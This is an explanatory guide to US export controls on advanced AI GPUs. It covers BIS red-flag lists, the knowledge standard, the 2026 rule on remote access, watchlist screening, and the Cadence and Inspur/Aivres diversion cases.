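# Red flags in sales of advanced GPUs: how sellers screen customers and what to do when something looks wrong

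## Export controls on AI chips and what a seller is expected to know

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but training and running AI models relies on the same kind of arithmetic. The most powerful GPUs go into data centres, usually eight to a server. For the purposes of export law, an advanced GPU is a data-centre AI chip, or a server containing such chips, powerful enough to fall under US export controls. These controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

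Under the EAR, a seller needs a government licence to send advanced GPUs to certain countries, and to certain companies wherever they are. A buyer with no hope of a licence may try to get the chips through somebody who doesn't need one. This is called diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a user, use or destination that the rules forbid or that nobody declared. BIS has limited means of catching it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Bruna Avellar, an independent researcher, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy attribute the agency's difficulties largely to a small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would close the gap. Much of the work of catching diversion therefore falls on sellers. BIS expects them to look out for red flags, which are circumstances in a sale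 that give reasonable suspicion that the goods may go to a forbidden user, use or destination.

### Why the controls exist and how they grew

BIS justifies the controls on grounds of national security and foreign policy. Most recently, its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warned that enough computing power can train models that help a state build better weapons, spy through computer networks, disrupt them, or spread disinformation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as part of a wider geopolitical effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind frontier AI, for civilian as well as military uses. This wider reading fits the rules better, since a Chinese company with no known military work also needs a licence.

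China is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group.

The first controls on AI chips date from October 2022. A year later BIS revised them and introduced total processing performance, a measure of chip power that the newest rule also uses. In December 2024 two more rules followed, aimed at China's ability to make its own advanced chips. On the same day, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Exports to organisations on this list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes that the package also included new "foreign direct product" rules.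 Such rules extend the EAR to goods that a factory abroad makes with US technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence to be shipped between two Asian countries.

Two further rules came in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with the factories that make chips to other companies' designs and the firms that package and test them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the two rules as one effort to close off China's access to advanced computing. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and promised a replacement, but did not settle what it would contain. Morrison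 Foerster points out that for the next eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, because some of them had only codified earlier BIS guidance. The rule was formally repealed in November 2026.

### Who sells to whom

Avellar and Grunewald describe three routes by which Nvidia's advanced GPUs reach their end users, the organisations that will operate them. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build servers around the chips, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. A third group buys through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they usually sell to resellers rather than end customers. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world.

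How much a company can learn about the end user depends mainly on how many sales separate them. A chip designer that sells straight to a data-centre operator can ask about the site, the power supply and the planned workload. If it sells the same chips to a server maker, it knows only what the server maker chooses to pass on. The server maker often knows more, because a large order needs a configuration, a delivery address and sometimes a team to install the machines. But if a distributor places the order, the server maker may have only the distributor's word for who the next buyer is, and the distributor may have only the reseller's. The reseller deals directly with the customer, but it is likely to have the smallest compliance staff in the chain, and if the chips are being diverted, it may be involved.

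Sometimes even the reseller doesn't know who will use the chips. Many buyers are infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, which rent out computing power over a network. Such a buyer can be truthful about its business and keep the servers at the declared address while a customer in another country runs models on them.

An auditor can match invoices, air waybills, warehouse receipts and licences to check that a consignment moved as declared. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low in effectiveness because people forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures, and they consider it impractical to follow every chip through every resale. They rate know-your-customer (KYC) checks somewhat higher. In a KYC check, the seller asks who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. These checks take place before export, so they do not show the seller what happens to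 the chips afterwards.

### Who is liable after a resale

Suppose a server maker sells to a distributor in good faith, the distributor sells to a reseller, and the reseller ships the machines to China without a licence. The reseller has broken US law even if it is a foreign company that has never done business in America. US agencies describe this principle as "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine a foreign reseller itself, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict and usually extradite the defendant. Investigators may also need a foreign government's help to get the reseller's records.

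Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server builders, which are higher up the supply chain, are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Their liability therefore depends largely on what counts as knowledge.

A seller can violate the EAR without knowing it. The first offence listed in BIS's *Part 764* is doing anything the EAR prohibit, and it has no knowledge requirement. A company that sends advanced GPUs without a licence directly to a destination that requires one has committed a violation, whatever it believed. Knowledge becomes decisive when the sale looks lawful because the declared buyer and destination need no licence, and the problem is what the buyer does next.

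A seller can also become liable after delivery. Part 764 prohibits anyone from selling, transporting, financing, forwarding or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A server maker that learns its machines have gone to a forbidden user and then sends an engineer to repair them commits a separate violation. Statements made to BIS or to carry out an export remain in effect, so a company that certified an end user and later learns of a material change must notify BIS in writing. Sanctions range from civil fines to a denial order, which can bar a company from exporting. For wilful violations, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison.

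### What counts as knowledge

BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. An investigator may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. A sales manager who was never certain where the chips were going can still have had knowledge, if the evidence shows that the answer was fairly plain and the manager chose not to look.

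In 2004 BIS proposed broadening the definition of "knowledge" by adding a "reasonable person" standard and dropping the phrase "high probability". The definition in force in August 2026 includes neither change. On paper, a careless seller who honestly failed to notice anything wrong is therefore in a different position from one who noticed a problem and went ahead with the sale.

BIS's official guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, lets a company rely on its customer's statements, with no duty to investigate them, if nothing in the information it receives looks wrong and no specific provision of the EAR demands more. A red flag removes that protection, and the company must then inquire. If it cannot explain the circumstance and ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having had knowledge, and the sale may be a violation.

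This arrangement gives a seller a motive to avoid learning about red flags. BIS calls such avoidance self-blinding, and gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the real end use. Such a policy doesn't protect the firm and usually increases the penalty. Withholding what sales staff know from the compliance office doesn't protect the firm either, because BIS may attribute an employee's knowledge to the company.

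The largest recent illustration concerns software rather than chips. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes tools for designing semiconductors, pleaded guilty and settled with BIS in a combined resolution of $140 million. BIS had put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List in February 2015. Cadence went on doing business with a purchaser called Central South CAD Center, which according to the settlement was an alias of the university. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, collects the facts from which BIS concluded that Cadence had reason to know:

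- The customer's address closely matched one on the university's campus.
- Some of Cadence's staff in China wrote the customer's initials next to the university's Chinese name.
- Technical staff installed hardware at university sites.
- Finance staff looking into the customer's credit found no history and no presence on the internet.

No single department at Cadence knew all the facts. The company employed one export control officer in the period, and the authorities did not allege that this person knew any of them. Carlson explains the outcome by the "collective knowledge" doctrine, under which a court may combine what separate employees know and attribute the total to the company, though it may not establish intent in the same way. In January 2019 Cadence also asked the customer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but on Carlson's reading this neither prevented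 nor reduced the penalty.

Carlson runs a compliance consultancy and has an interest in exporters taking the case seriously, but the settlement does bring the definition closer to the abandoned 2004 proposal. BIS wrote that the failed credit check "should have prompted further due diligence", which is close to asking what a reasonable company would have done.

### The rule of November 2026

The newest controls took effect on 19 November 2026. They use "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the term. Two parts of the controls matter most to GPU sellers.

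A seller now needs a licence to send advanced GPUs to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. No licence is required under this rule if the chips are for a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States and the exporter meets reporting conditions. For example, an exporter that meets these conditions can supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but not a Malaysian company's.

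The second part deals with rented computing power. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. A data centre abroad could therefore serve customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, and presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls.

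A seller now needs a licence if it has knowledge that the chips will go into a data centre providing a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies wherever in the world the data centre is. BIS decides on applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

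"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. This puts different kinds of calculation on one scale, since a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Nvidia's H100, in its standard server version, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It takes about 760 of these chips, or 95 servers of eight, to reach 12,000,000. With a newer chip that has twice the TPP, 380 would be enough.

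A data centre in Japan with 5,000 H100s would provide about 7.9 million TPP if it rented 500 of them to a Chinese company, which is below the threshold. Renting out 800 would provide 12.6 million and exceed it. Splitting the 800 evenly between two sites would still exceed the threshold if the sites are "linked data centres", because BIS adds their totals together. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a single whole.

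The control also applies if the use of the chips changes after the sale. If the Japanese operator buys its chips for local customers and a year later rents 800 of them to the Chinese company, the operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get the licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold with such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, which is unsurprising given the agency's opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold and the method of adding up sites could still change.

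To comply, chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must carry out what BIS calls "robust due diligence". This includes finding out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies. A delivery address that raises no concerns is weaker evidence than it used to be that a sale is allowed. A seller supplying a cloud company in Japan has reason to ask who owns it, who will rent the machines, and how many they will rent. The licence requirement for data centres uses the same definition of knowledge as in the Cadence case, so a seller who sees signs of a large Chinese tenant and doesn't ask about them may already know enough to need a licence.

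## The official lists of red flags

Two BIS documents list the red flags that matter for GPU sales. Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR is a general list covering all kinds of goods, and it had grown to 29 numbered entries by September 2025. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025, adds eleven flags specific to advanced chips and the servers containing them.

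The general list is part of the Code of Federal Regulations, although BIS says in its introduction to the list that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". BIS issued the chip guidance as a separate notice, without amending the regulations. Neither document makes shipping despite a red flag an offence in itself, but an unexplained red flag can count as evidence of knowledge. BIS also describes both lists as incomplete, so a seller who ignores a plainly strange order gets little protection from the fact that neither list covers it.

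### How the general list grew

The first twelve entries date from the 1990s. The list entered the EAR in March 1996, was amended once in 1997, and then stayed the same for sixteen years. These entries describe customers who would strike an experienced salesperson as odd. One is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Another is a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item that people normally finance. A third knows little about the product's performance but still wants it, and a fourth wants to send chip-making equipment to a country with no electronics industry.

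All twelve of these signs can still come up in a GPU sale because none depends on a particular technology. BIS's advice on using the list has hardly changed either. A copy of BIS's *Know Your Customer Guidance* archived in 2008 has nearly the same wording as the current text, including the example of a customer who orders 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. BIS staff still start with the old entries when they train exporters. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of BIS training slides by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, lists six "basic red flags", all from the 1990s part of the list, and leaves out cash payment.

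In 2013 and 2014 BIS added two entries about military and space equipment, numbers 13 and 14. GPU sellers can ignore them, but number 13 introduced a method that the chip guidance also uses, comparing the size of an order with what the customer could possibly use. In BIS's example, a customer orders enough parts to service a hundred military items of one type, but the seller knows that the country has only two or none.

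The list then grew quickly because of the chip controls. In the October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) added numbers 15 to 19, most of which are meant for companies that make chips or supply chip factories. Number 19, for example, concerns a factory that is asked to produce a chip for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 destination. It applies if the product will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips. A technical note gives a way to estimate the number of transistors, which is to multiply their density by the area of the chip. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip of 800 square millimetres has about 80 billion, which is above the threshold. Only numbers 17 and 18 directly concern GPU sellers. They cover customers who build supercomputers, or who supply companies in China, Macau or another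 D:5 destination that do.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight more flags, by the count of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Five of them, numbers 21 to 25, deal with problems familiar in the GPU trade.

Red flag 21 applies when the seller cannot tell who will ultimately own or use the goods. BIS gives the example of a distributor with no factory that orders chip-making equipment that the supplier normally customises for the user or installs. The distributor would not run the equipment itself, so there must be another buyer whom the seller doesn't know. BIS adds that the flag matters most for goods whose end user the seller would typically know, including advanced computing items. How broadly the flag applies is open to interpretation. Distributors handle a large part of ordinary GPU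 sales, so the flag would be of little use if every order from a distributor raised it. It makes more sense to apply it to an order for servers built to a detailed specification for a site that nobody will identify.

Red flags 22 and 23 concern requests that arrive after a sale. Under number 22, a server maker might receive a support request for machines in China that it has no record of selling there, and that BIS would almost certainly have refused to license. If it repairs them without finding out how they got there, it risks acting with knowledge of a violation. Number 23 covers goods that a third party has altered for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence.

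BIS wrote red flags 24 and 25 to catch listed companies that continue their business under a new name. One is a new customer that shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List. The other is a new customer that asks for a product the seller once designed for a customer BIS has since listed. A seller that keeps poor records of whom it dealt with and what it built for them will probably miss both.

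BIS added red flag 28, on AI models, in January 2025 and red flag 29, on ownership, in September 2025. They brought the total to fifteen new entries in under two years, one more than in the previous 27 years. The newer entries require different skills. A salesperson can notice that a customer is evasive, but estimating a chip's transistor count or checking a company's licence history takes an engineer or a lawyer.

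### The eleven flags for advanced chips

BIS issued the chip guidance the day after it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It released two other documents at the same time, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025). One warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US law, and the other dealt with supplying chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. Arnold & Porter reads the three together as a shift from trying to ration chips around the world to using the threat of enforcement to get stricter voluntary checks from companies. The guidance supports this reading, because BIS offers the flags as something that "can assist companies" but also warns that it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence, even if the company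 has broken no rule.

Most of the flags describe facts that a seller can look up, such as the customer's address, website, headquarters location and date of first purchases, whereas the 1990s list often relied on the customer's manner. One flag concerns a data centre operator that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space for the machines it has ordered. That capacity is hard to fake convincingly, because a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a hundred such servers can need about a megawatt, not counting cooling. Elsewhere in the document, BIS also mentions, without numbering them, a telephone number from a different country than the one where the customer claims to be and a refusal to sign the statements that the seller asks for.

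Many honest buyers match flags that are based on simple facts. Flag 1 applies to a customer that received no exports of advanced GPUs before October 2022, when the controls began. Flag 2 applies to a customer that had received some but received significantly more afterwards. A buyer avoids both only if it had such chips before the controls and has not bought many more since. Demand for GPUs soared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so hardly any serious buyer fits that description. Sellers may also struggle to apply flag 2, because they see only their own shipments and not those of their competitors.

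Flag 1 covers domestic customers as well as foreign ones. Its wording is loose, because a buyer who takes delivery inside the United States doesn't receive an export, but the intention is clear enough. Flag 3, on residential addresses, also mentions domestic customers, and BIS applies flags 4 and 8 to companies "wherever located".

BIS says only that it wrote the guidance in response to diversion schemes it had identified, but it probably included domestic buyers because a sale from one American company to another needs no export licence. Someone who wants GPUs for China can set up a company in California, buy the servers like any local customer, and ship them abroad later. A seller that screened only its exports would not check this buyer. It could still be liable, because the ban on selling goods with knowledge that a violation is about to occur also applies to domestic sales. Red flag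 12 on the general list covers part of this problem, a buyer who is evasive about whether the goods are for domestic use or export. The chip guidance goes further, because a domestic buyer can now raise a flag even if no one has asked it a question.

### The flags by family

The table groups the flags that can arise in a GPU sale into seven families. "General" means the list in Supplement No. 3, and "Chip" means the May 2025 guidance. The table leaves out general entries about military parts or chip manufacturing. BIS explains its reasoning for some entries, mainly those from December 2024. For the others, the last column gives the most likely reason. A freight forwarder is a company that arranges transport for others, and a consignee is the recipient named on the shipping papers.

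| Family | Sign | Source and number | Why it suggests diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed parties | A new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List | General 24 | The listed company may be buying under another name |
| Listed parties | A new customer wants something designed or modified for a customer that is now on the Entity List | General 25 | The new customer may have taken over the listed company's work |
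| Listed parties | The customer's address matches or resembles one on the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties | Chip 7 | The two may be the same organisation |
| Listed parties | The seller knows that an owner of a foreign party to the sale is on the Entity List or the Military End-User List (suspended) | General 29 | The owner may get the use of the chips |
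| Business fit | The customer is reluctant to discuss the end use | General 1 | A true answer might stop the sale |
| Business fit | The product does not suit the buyer's line of business | General 2 | The buyer may be acting for someone else |
| Business fit | The product does not suit the technical level of the destination country | General 3 | The country may be only a stop on the way |
| Business fit | The buyer knows little about the product's performance but still wants it | General 6 | Someone else may have chosen it |
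| Business fit | The customer makes items for companies in Macau or a D:5 destination that are involved with supercomputers | General 17 | The chips could end up in those machines |
| Business fit | The seller knows that the customer intends to build supercomputers or chips that the rules restrict | General 18 | The planned use may need a licence |
| Business fit | The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Chip 10 | The chips could not run there |
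| Payment | The customer will pay cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance | General 5 | The buyer may want to avoid a lender's questions |
| Payment | A company in a third country, with no apparent connection to the sale, pays for it or arranges it | Kawasaki and colleagues | The payer may be the real buyer |
| Service | The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance | General 7 | A visiting engineer would see where the goods are |
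| Service | Someone requests service for goods that probably lacked a required licence | General 22 | Someone may already have diverted them |
| Service | Someone requests service for goods that a third party has altered for a more advanced use | General 23 | The new use may need a licence that nobody has |
| Delivery | Delivery dates are vague, or the destination is out of the way | General 8 | The buyer may have no real site for the goods |
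| Delivery | The final destination is a freight forwarder, or the consignee is a bank, mail centre or similar business | General 9, Chip 6 | Such a business has no use for a large number of GPUs |
| Delivery | The route or packaging does not suit the product, transport method or destination | General 10 and 11 | The goods may be going somewhere else |
| Delivery | The buyer is evasive about whether the goods are for domestic use or export | General 12 | The buyer may plan to export them without a licence |
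| Delivery | It is unclear who will own or use the goods | General 21 | The seller cannot screen an unknown user |
| Delivery | The customer gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use | Chip 3 | The chips must be meant for another place |
| Delivery | The delivery or installation address is unknown | Chip 5 | The seller cannot tell whether the destination needs a licence |
| Delivery | The purchaser's address is in a country to which the chips need a licence | Chip 9 | The purchaser may take the chips home from wherever it receives them |
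| Company | The customer has little or no business background | General 4 | It may exist only to make this purchase |
| Company | The customer received no advanced GPUs before October 2022 | Chip 1 | It may have entered the trade to supply companies that the controls cut off |
| Company | The customer received significantly more advanced GPUs after October 2022 | Chip 2 | It may be buying for companies that the controls cut off |
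| Company | The company has little presence online, or its English and other websites differ suspiciously | Chip 4 | It may be a front, or may show foreign sellers only part of its business |
| Company | The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Chip 8 | The end user may exist only on paper |
| Company | The seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Chip 5 | A parent in China would make a licence necessary |
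| Rented computing | A cloud provider cannot confirm that none of its users has headquarters in China | Chip 11 | A Chinese company could use the chips without anyone moving them |

Some flags could go into more than one family. A virtual office, for instance, raises doubts about both the company and where the chips will go. The families also vary widely in size. The two lists have only one entry on payment, the cash flag from the 1990s, and the chip guidance adds nothing to it. The second payment sign in the table comes from the training slides, where Kawasaki and colleagues address it to freight forwarders, not sellers. Companies rarely buy servers with cash, so the second sign is probably more useful, and a seller's finance department is better placed than a forwarder to notice it.

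One order can raise several flags. Suppose a company founded in Tokyo in 2024 orders 40 servers, gives a logistics firm's warehouse as the final destination and declines installation. The company is new (General 4), cannot have bought GPUs before October 2022 (Chip 1), has named a consignee with no use for the servers (General 9 and Chip 6) and has turned down a routine service (General 7). All of this could be innocent, since a young cloud company may need to store its servers until its building is ready and may have its own engineers to install them.

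BIS doesn't weight the flags or say how many should stop a sale. Under the general guidance, a single flag obliges the seller to inquire, whether it is a missing website or an address shared with a listed company. Sellers have to decide for themselves how thoroughly to investigate each flag, from a few minutes of checking to a site visit.

### Which entries apply in December 2026

BIS has removed number 28, which concerned cloud providers, from the general list. The AI Diffusion Rule, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), introduced this flag. The rule also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) under control list entry 4E091. If a provider helped train such a model for a company headquartered outside a group of favoured countries, it had to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, because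 weights are digital and can easily leave the country.

Red Flag 28 stayed in the published list after BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, until the rule of November 2026 removed it. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter article, Gayed (2026) lists the deletion among the changes and mentions no change to any other red flag. Morrison Foerster confirm that 4E091 has also been removed, so the flag would have had nothing left to apply to. Copies of the list from before 19 November still include Red Flag 28, and sellers who built their checklists from an older copy should switch to the current list.

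The eleven chip flags remain useful, but the November 2026 rule has made two of them out of date. Chip 9 refers to purchasers in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions. It does not mention the five countries, including Malaysia, that the rule added. A seller using a checklist copied from the 2025 guidance would therefore not flag a purchaser in Kuala Lumpur on this point.

Chip 11, on cloud providers with Chinese users, has gained legal force. When BIS wrote it, renting computing power to a Chinese company raised a licensing problem mainly if someone knew that the resulting model would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. Now civilian work can require a licence too, if the computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. Unlike the rule, the flag has no minimum, so one small Chinese customer is enough to raise it. The flag covers only China, while the rule also covers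 Macau and every D:5 destination.

Red flag 29 is still in the text but suspended. It comes from the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Unlike most red flags, it specifies how the seller must inquire. A seller that knows a foreign party to the sale has a listed owner must determine the percentage owned. If it can't, it must obtain whatever licence the owner's listing would require, unless an exception applies. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* explains that listed owners' shares are added together, so three listed companies with 20% each would exceed the threshold.

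BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Number 28 has been deleted and number 29 is suspended, so 27 entries on the general list are in force. Of these, 19 can arise in a GPU sale.

The suspension matters less for advanced GPUs than for most other goods. These chips already need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the parent is on no list. Number 29 would mainly add cases where several listed companies hold shares and none is the parent, or where the listed owner is from a country outside D:5.

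Ownership can still be a warning sign while the percentage rule is suspended. According to the law firm Blank Rome, restrictions now generally apply only to the listed company itself, but BIS still expects exporters to assess red flags when they deal with an unlisted subsidiary. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that when BIS published the Affiliates Rule, it also described a significant minority stake, or shared board members, as a red flag that a seller should resolve. A seller who finds a listed company among a customer's shareholders therefore has good reason to ask about it now. Large GPU orders can take months to deliver, so if BIS lets the suspension lapse, a sale agreed in December could need a licence by the time the servers are ready to ship.

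## Inspur and Aivres: buyers linked to listed companies

Sellers usually start checking a new customer by searching for its name on government lists, which compliance staff call watchlist screening. This is quick and cheap, and it works well when a listed company orders under its own name. But a listed company can also order under another name or buy through a company in which it holds shares. To find these buyers, the seller has to check owners, addresses and managers as well as names.

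### How watchlist screening works

The Consolidated Screening List combines lists from three US departments. The Commerce Department's part includes the Entity List, the Military End-User List, people under denial orders, and the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to check. The Treasury adds its Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans generally may not do business, and the State Department adds companies barred from the arms trade. The consequences of a match depend on the list. If a customer is on the Entity List, the seller usually needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. A company on the Unverified List can often still buy goods after signing a statement about how it will use them.

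The seller should search for every party to the sale. In its chip guidance, BIS suggests asking whether the customer is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee or the end user, and who the next customer is if the goods are for resale. The seller should include all of them in the search, along with the freight forwarder and whoever is paying. A careful seller also searches for directors and large shareholders, and repeats the search before shipping in case BIS has listed someone since the order.

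An exact search finds only identical text, so a missing hyphen can make it miss a match. Screening software usually removes punctuation and legal endings such as "Co., Ltd.", then looks for approximate matches too. One common method counts the single-letter changes (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn one name into the other. Dividing the count by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The seller sets a threshold, and a person reviews every name that scores above it.

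Chinese names cause trouble for this method. The listed university in the Cadence case is 国防科技大学, which the Justice Department (2025) also gives in a short form, 国防科大. The full name is "Guofang Keji Daxue" in Latin letters and "National University of Defense Technology" in English. These share no words, so software that compares spelling will treat them as unrelated. BIS can add other versions of a name to an entry as aliases. Those BIS added for this university include "Hunan Guofang Keji University" (TechEDT, 2025). Comparing spelling also produces false alarms, because many different Chinese names look the same in Latin letters when the tones are left out, as they usually are.

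Suppose the Entity List includes Luoshan Computing Technology Co., Ltd. of Wuhan, and a server maker has set its alert threshold at 80%. (All companies in this example are invented.) Loshan Systems K.K. in Osaka orders 60 servers. The software ignores the generic words and compares "Loshan" with "Luoshan". They differ by one letter out of seven, so the score is 1 − 1/7, or 86%, which triggers an alert. Another customer, Roshan Systems, differs by two letters, scores 71% and passes. A threshold of 70% would flag it too, although Roshan is a common name in India and the company probably has nothing to do with Wuhan. If the Wuhan company translated the second half of its name and called a subsidiary Mount Luo Systems, the score would be close to zero and no sensible threshold would catch it.

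To resolve the alert, an analyst compares details such as the Osaka company's address, registration number and directors with the list entry. BIS advises sellers to ask new customers for a copy of their business licence, which may show the name in its original characters. If the company is named after the city of Leshan (乐山), spelled Loshan on older maps, and shares no directors or owners with the Wuhan company (罗山), the analyst can clear the match and record why. If the characters are the same and the companies share a director, the order has to wait until the seller understands the connection.

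Once the seller confirms a match, it must cut the customer off everywhere. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Cadence ended its business with Huawei and two other companies after they were listed, but gaps in its systems let them keep downloading software.

### Inspur's affiliate in California

BIS put Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, on the Entity List in March 2023. Inspur then renamed its California subsidiary, Inspur Systems, to Aivres, which kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). BIS listed six more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025 but left Aivres out. Asia Times reported that Aivres was still not on the list as of September 2026.

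A search for "Aivres" would therefore have found nothing, but public documents recorded its connection to Inspur. According to Asia Times, Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit described Aivres Systems as its wholly owned US distributor in August 2023, where an earlier filing had named Inspur Systems. The next annual report, in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for links to listed companies. Such a search would have found the link between Aivres and Inspur if it included older filings. A supplier that had already dealt with Inspur Systems could also have recognised the address and the people from its own records.

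In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced one group of Aivres's servers. Aivres bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia and built them into 32 server racks. According to Fudzilla's retelling, *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*, Aivres sold the racks for roughly $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms group Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which bought them only after Aivres had found a Chinese customer to use them. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health.

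Accounts of what happened to the servers differ. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says the chips went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* says a company in Jakarta runs them and INF Tech has access. The second account is more plausible because Tom's Hardware also reports that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, which they could hardly have done if someone had shipped the servers to China without a licence.

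The arrangement could be legal because none of its steps needed a licence at the time. Nvidia sold to Aivres inside the United States. Aivres then exported to Indonesia, which the chip controls did not yet cover. BIS had also said in earlier opinions that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power.

The Indonesian sale was a small part of Aivres's business. The New York Times put its exports to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026 at $5.6 billion or more, including over $3 billion in servers with Blackwell chips. According to Asia Times, ByteDance and Alibaba were among the Chinese companies that ended up using these servers. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 500 Aivres systems in Malaysia, worth more than $2.5 billion. Aivres also supplied Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation,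 according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion*.

None of these reports mentions a charge against Aivres. Four officials told the New York Times that the government had begun looking into its business, but it was unclear how far the inquiry had got. An Nvidia spokesman said the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with the rules. The ownership of Aivres is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal put Inspur's share at 33%, which PC Gamer describes as a stake in Aivres's parent company. Some Chinese commentators say the state-owned China Greatwall Technology now controls Aivres, but they cite no official announcement.

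Aivres would need a licence to repeat the Indonesian sale today, for two reasons. First, Indonesia is one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, and the exemption for American companies would not cover Indosat. Second, the computing power would exceed the new limit on supplying Chinese customers. Blackwell chips have at least twice the TPP of an H100, so 2,300 of them would provide more than 70 million TPP, about six times the limit.

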